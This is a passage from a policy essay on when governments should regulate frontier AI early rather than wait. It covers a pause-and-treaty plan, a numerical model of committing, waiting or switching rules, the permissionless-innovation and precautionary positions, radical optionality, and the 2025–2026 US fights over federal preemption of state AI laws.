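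A month is also very short. The Intelsat talks, which were mostly about telephone calls, took 27 months. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand and to have help from AI during the month, and they could extend the pause if needed. Each extension would reduce the leading country's advantage and give others more time to steal its models. He concedes the plan suits only a world where the leader is more than a month ahead and the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. He also imagines AI researchers forming a union and refusing to work unless the United States kept its promise to pause. That might work if the panel acted early, but by the time of an intelligence explosion, AI might be doing much of the researchers' work.

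The treaties could still fail if the United States became overwhelmingly powerful a year later and ignored them. If it used that year to secure its position for the next ten, it might reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. He replies that American leaders might choose to comply because they care about more than narrow national interest, and that the convention could require further AI development to take place in an international project. Such a project would bring back the problems of switches and voting shares, but negotiators would know much more about what they were dividing.

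Intelsat's history suggests a way to start talks even if the panel never declares the threshold crossed. The 1964 agreement called for a report within a year of the global system's start, "and in any case not later than 1st January 1969". The committee reported in December 1968, before its satellites covered every continent, so the fixed date probably did more to start the talks than the technical milestone. Governments could likewise agree to hold a convention when the panel declares the threshold crossed, or in 2030 if it has not done so by then. They could also have a standing committee publish draft treaties every year, including versions that the United States and China each dislike, so that delegates would have texts to debate from the start.

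## When is it better to bind early than to wait?

A government that delays a decision to wait for evidence is betting that nothing irreparable will happen first. This is often a good bet, but sometimes a legislature would do better to pass a rule it only half understands.

### The case for binding early

Binding early makes more sense when a harm cannot be undone. Dickinson and Frazier prefer lawsuits to early statutes partly because trials bring out facts about a technology's failures that no legislator could have predicted. That approach works for a faulty product, but if the first failure is an engineered pandemic, the facts will come out too late to prevent it.

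Political openings for regulation also close. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that Congress never passed meaningful regulation of social media despite the long debate after 2016. Judges and juries have done most of the regulating instead, which is roughly what Dickinson and Frazier recommend for AI.

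Supporters of AI regulation think they have an opening now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Trahan urges Congress to act before the 2028 presidential election, because the next president will inherit whatever rules are or aren't in place by then. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim agrees that a strong law has become much more likely, but doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. If he is right, the opening exists mainly because voters were angry about other things, such as prices and the conflict with Iran, and it could close for reasons that also have little to do with AI.

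A legislature can also waste an opening to pass laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act during such an opening, and a weak law might use up the chance to pass a stronger one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later. A closing window is therefore a good reason to have a sound bill ready, but it doesn't justify passing whichever bill is available.

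Institutions also take years to build. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, its main duties would begin in September 2028, a few weeks before the presidential election. Dickinson and Frazier would see some merit in the delay, since they want duties to begin only once officials can enforce them competently. But officials rarely get the money to build that competence until a law gives them duties to enforce.

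Meanwhile, other arrangements become harder to change. State frontier AI laws are already modeled on the leading developers' voluntary practices, and something similar may be happening with audits. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, while Congress is still considering who should be allowed to do that work. By the time Congress decides, developers will have signed contracts and will want it to accept the auditors they chose.

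### Putting numbers on the choice

The earlier choice was between two rules, one 60 percent likely to be right and the other 40 percent. In this version, the right rule is still worth 100, but the wrong one does 100 worth of damage instead of being worthless. The legislature has three options.

- It can commit irrevocably to the likelier rule, which yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20 on average.
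- It can wait until evidence reveals the right rule. If the delay costs 30, this yields 100 − 30 = 70.
- It can adopt the likelier rule now and switch if it proves wrong. If switching costs 50, this yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − 50) = 80.

Waiting beats an irrevocable commitment unless the delay costs more than 80. Acting now and switching later if necessary beats waiting as long as a switch costs less than 75. The legislature has to switch only 40 percent of the time, so the expected cost at that threshold is 0.4 × 75 = 30. The less it costs to change a rule, the less reason there is to wait before adopting it, though people who like flexible rules often like waiting too.

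The result depends on some generous assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they fail.

| Strategy | Basic case | Evidence never arrives half the time | Lack of the right rule does 100 of permanent harm in the meantime | A wrong rule does 50 of permanent harm before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the likelier rule | 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Wait, then choose | 70 | 30 | −30 | 70 |
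| Act now, switch if wrong | 80 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

Waiting is much less attractive if the evidence may never settle the question, because the legislature could bear the losses from delay and still have to guess. If delay causes a loss of 30, waiting is better than even an irrevocable commitment only if the chance of learning the answer exceeds 37.5 percent.

Irreversible harm changes the result more, and its effect depends on where the harm comes from. In the fourth column, it comes from not having the right rule. For example, there could be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of 100,000 before the evidence arrives, which only the right rule would prevent. Waiting is then the worst choice, even compared with permanently committing to a rule that has a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

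In the last column, the wrong rule itself does the permanent harm. It might bankrupt the developers of a safer technology, or give officials a power that they use to escape control. Waiting is then better than acting first, as it is whenever that harm exceeds 25. So people deciding whether to act early need to consider whether the proposed rule could do something irreversible, as well as whether AI could.

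Nobody can measure these quantities for a real AI law, but some comparisons are fairly easy. Legislators have little reason to delay a duty to report accidents, because it is easy to repeal, does little lasting damage if it turns out to be pointless, and produces some of the evidence they are waiting for. Requiring a licence to release models could prevent a disaster but could also entrench a few companies or an abusive government, so the case for acting early depends much more on how likely the disaster is.

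### Permissionless innovation

The best-known defence of acting late is *Permissionless Innovation*, a 2014 book by the libertarian policy analyst Adam Thierer. He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He believes societies learn by trial and error, so a government that forbids trials to avoid the worst outcomes also gives up the best ones. According to Winter and Bullock, his approach to AI is for the government to enforce existing laws and help industry develop voluntary standards.

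Nuclear power is the usual example of harm from overcautious regulation. Winter and Bullock think air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulators had let nuclear power become cheap. Regulation is only partly to blame for the shortage of reactors, but the example still shows that a cautious rule can also cause deaths, and that its victims are harder to identify.

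Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that truly transformative AI would probably have comparable military uses. They suspect that people who want to leave AI to the market are tacitly assuming it won't become very powerful. This is a strong argument against having no rules at all, but a weaker one against Thierer, whose principle has an exception for serious harm. He and his critics mostly disagree about how much proof a government needs before it uses that exception. With an engineered virus, the government might not have that proof until there was an epidemic.

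### Precaution

The precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to the inventor. In its strictest form, nobody may do anything that might endanger the public until they have shown that it is safe, which would rule out almost any important technology. The EU uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating.

In 2014, Nassim Taleb and several colleagues defended a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to risks of ruin, meaning harm so widespread that recovery is impossible. Small risks add up, so a society that accepts a 1 percent chance of ruin every year has a 63 percent chance of it within a century. Later benefits cannot compensate, because nobody would be left to receive them. Taleb and his colleagues argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the wrong answer for such risks.

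Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it tells governments what to do about AI. They argue that authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies stopped. They also argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could raise the chance of ruin as well as lower it. The second reply is stronger because if ruin is possible either way, the mere possibility of an unlimited loss can't decide the question. The first depends on how other countries would respond, which a verified agreement might change.

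They also prefer a different rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is poor evidence about the worst risks, because if a technology had destroyed civilisation, no one would be around to record it.

The harder problem for precaution is deciding which technologies carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and his colleagues included genetically modified crops, which farmers have grown on a large scale since the 1990s without any such disaster. Even if the principle applies only to exceptional cases, someone has to identify them, usually from the same thin evidence that made people want a principle.

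### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, both lawyers, propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments would impose few restrictions for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. They assume that AI might, within ten years, transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, in ways nobody can yet foresee. Because a technology with that much military importance would eventually need some government oversight, they want officials to start preparing now.

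Besides collecting information from companies, they would have governments hire more experts than today's rules require and help developers protect their models from foreign spies. The United States could also create a reserve corps of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the American equivalent gets, and think even Britain's funding is far too low.

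The example above supports their emphasis on information. If spending made the evidence certain to arrive instead of 50 percent likely, the value of waiting would rise by 40 and the value of acting now by 30. Cutting the switching cost from 50 to 20 would add only 12. Both are worth paying for, but finding out sooner which rule is right is worth more.

Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort. They reason that with stakes this high, a 5 percent chance of doing some good would justify a programme even if its money were otherwise wasted. This reasoning resembles the argument about infinite harm that they find inconclusive. It also leaves out the chance that the programme makes things worse, for instance by giving an abusive government better tools. The case for spending more still holds, because actual spending is tiny compared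 with any reasonable estimate of what is at stake.

They consider the objection that a regulator given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected officials can supervise the regulator, and that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse. Most of the measures they recommend are hard to abuse, but letting an agency define which models a law covers is less so. The best support for their argument came two months after they wrote, when the government's improvised export controls showed that weak institutions do not prevent heavy-handed regulation.

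Others worry about democratic legitimacy, since an agency that can change rules quickly may skip public comment. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is likely to act even less democratically in a crisis. This is plausible, but their safeguard is oversight by Congress and the White House, and the White House has been the least open part of American AI policy this year. They take the danger of concentrated power more seriously than the worry about legitimacy, and left emergency powers out of their plan because of it.

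Winter and Bullock also respond to people who would rely on private governance. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has proposed private bodies that certify developers, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of competing private regulators. Winter and Bullock point out that both schemes need a capable government office to license those bodies and remove bad ones. A voluntary group of companies also cannot compel a member to follow its standards. This answer is convincing, and it applies to the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, which both rely on independent verifiers.

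The biggest gap in radical optionality is that it doesn't tell a government when to stop preparing and start restricting. Winter and Bullock admit that the time may come. They note that it would probably have been legal in April 2026 to release a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning, though this might have done significant harm. They use this as an argument for protecting whistleblowers, but it is also an argument for a binding rule, because the delay in making one already left the public exposed to that risk.

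Later events have also weakened their appeal to political realism. In April they wrote that sweeping measures such as a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. In November, voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America. These were local votes, and no national moratorium has passed. But people who had prepared only for what looked feasible in April would have had few ideas to offer by the winter.

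### How deregulation can entrench

A decision not to regulate can be as hard to reverse as a regulation. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to their main budget bill. The House passed the bill with the ban in it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trahan writes that the ban would have erased California's and New York's frontier laws before they took effect. This is a fair description of the original version, but the final text was milder, as Winter and Bullock explain. That version of the ban would have lasted five years, exempted "generally applicable laws" and applied only to states that took certain federal broadband money. A state could have kept its AI laws by refusing the money.

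Even so, the ban could easily have stayed in force after the reasons for it were gone. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expected it neither to repeal a broad ban nor to replace the state laws with federal ones. They say Congress had never displaced nearly all state regulation of an emerging technology before deciding how to regulate it federally. When Congress barred states from regulating air fares in 1978, it had forty years of experience with federal airline regulation. The ban would have been an early, nearly irrevocable commitment to the theory that states should not regulate AI.

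Its supporters had a serious concern that conflicting requirements in fifty states could make it impossible for developers to train a model once and sell it everywhere. The legal costs would hurt a start-up long before they hurt Google. The strictest large state might in effect set the rules for people who cannot vote there. Dickinson and Frazier count fifty "sticky" state statutes among the worst outcomes, and would accept a federal law that was narrow, temporary and based on evidence. The Trump administration added that regulation would help China catch up. Trahan replies that California has had a frontier law since January and is still home to many of the leading companies, though less than a year under a mild law is a weak test.

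The three state laws on frontier models are much alike, so the patchwork there is small so far. Winter and Bullock call the worry about burdensome state rules "almost purely hypothetical". They would let Congress wait to see which state laws cause trouble and then displace those. This is sensible if Congress can act, but the figure of 27 laws is a reason to doubt that it can, because a Congress too slow to repeal a bad ban may also be too slow to displace a bad state law.

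Despite the Senate vote, Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption again by November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trahan adds that the White House tried to put the ban into a defence bill and, when that failed, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws.

### The three-year compromise

In June 2026 Trahan herself helped write a preemption clause. It was part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft she released with Representative Obernolte, and would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their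 training data. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

This was much better than the moratorium, because it replaced state duties with federal ones and it expired. It also covered state laws on developing AI but not those on using it, where states differ most. That makes some sense, because a company can adjust a hiring tool for Colorado much more easily than it can train a separate model for Colorado.

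Critics thought three years was still too long. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said it would turn the floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Until the preemption ended, states could not have responded to new dangers in how developers build models, however quickly training methods improved. Legislatures would also have lost three years of practice. But Republicans may not have accepted any federal duties without temporary preemption.

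*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from the June draft. In July, the Act kept a narrower form of preemption. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

### What the new Congress may do

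By December, none of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws, a change Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Trahan's revised bill would also give independent evaluators access inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause a model.

Introducing bills is easier than passing them, however. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Hashim predicted after the election that a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, would pass in the first months of 2027. His early count suggested that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Those four Republicans could ask for preemption in return, and it might well come back in some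 form.

President Trump can also veto any bill, as Revell notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). Hashim thinks Trump might sign one, because a midterm defeat could make him distrust the advisers who opposed regulation. If he vetoed it, and Democrats held 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A stalemate would leave the state laws and the White House's informal licensing in place, and companies would spend two more years adapting to both.
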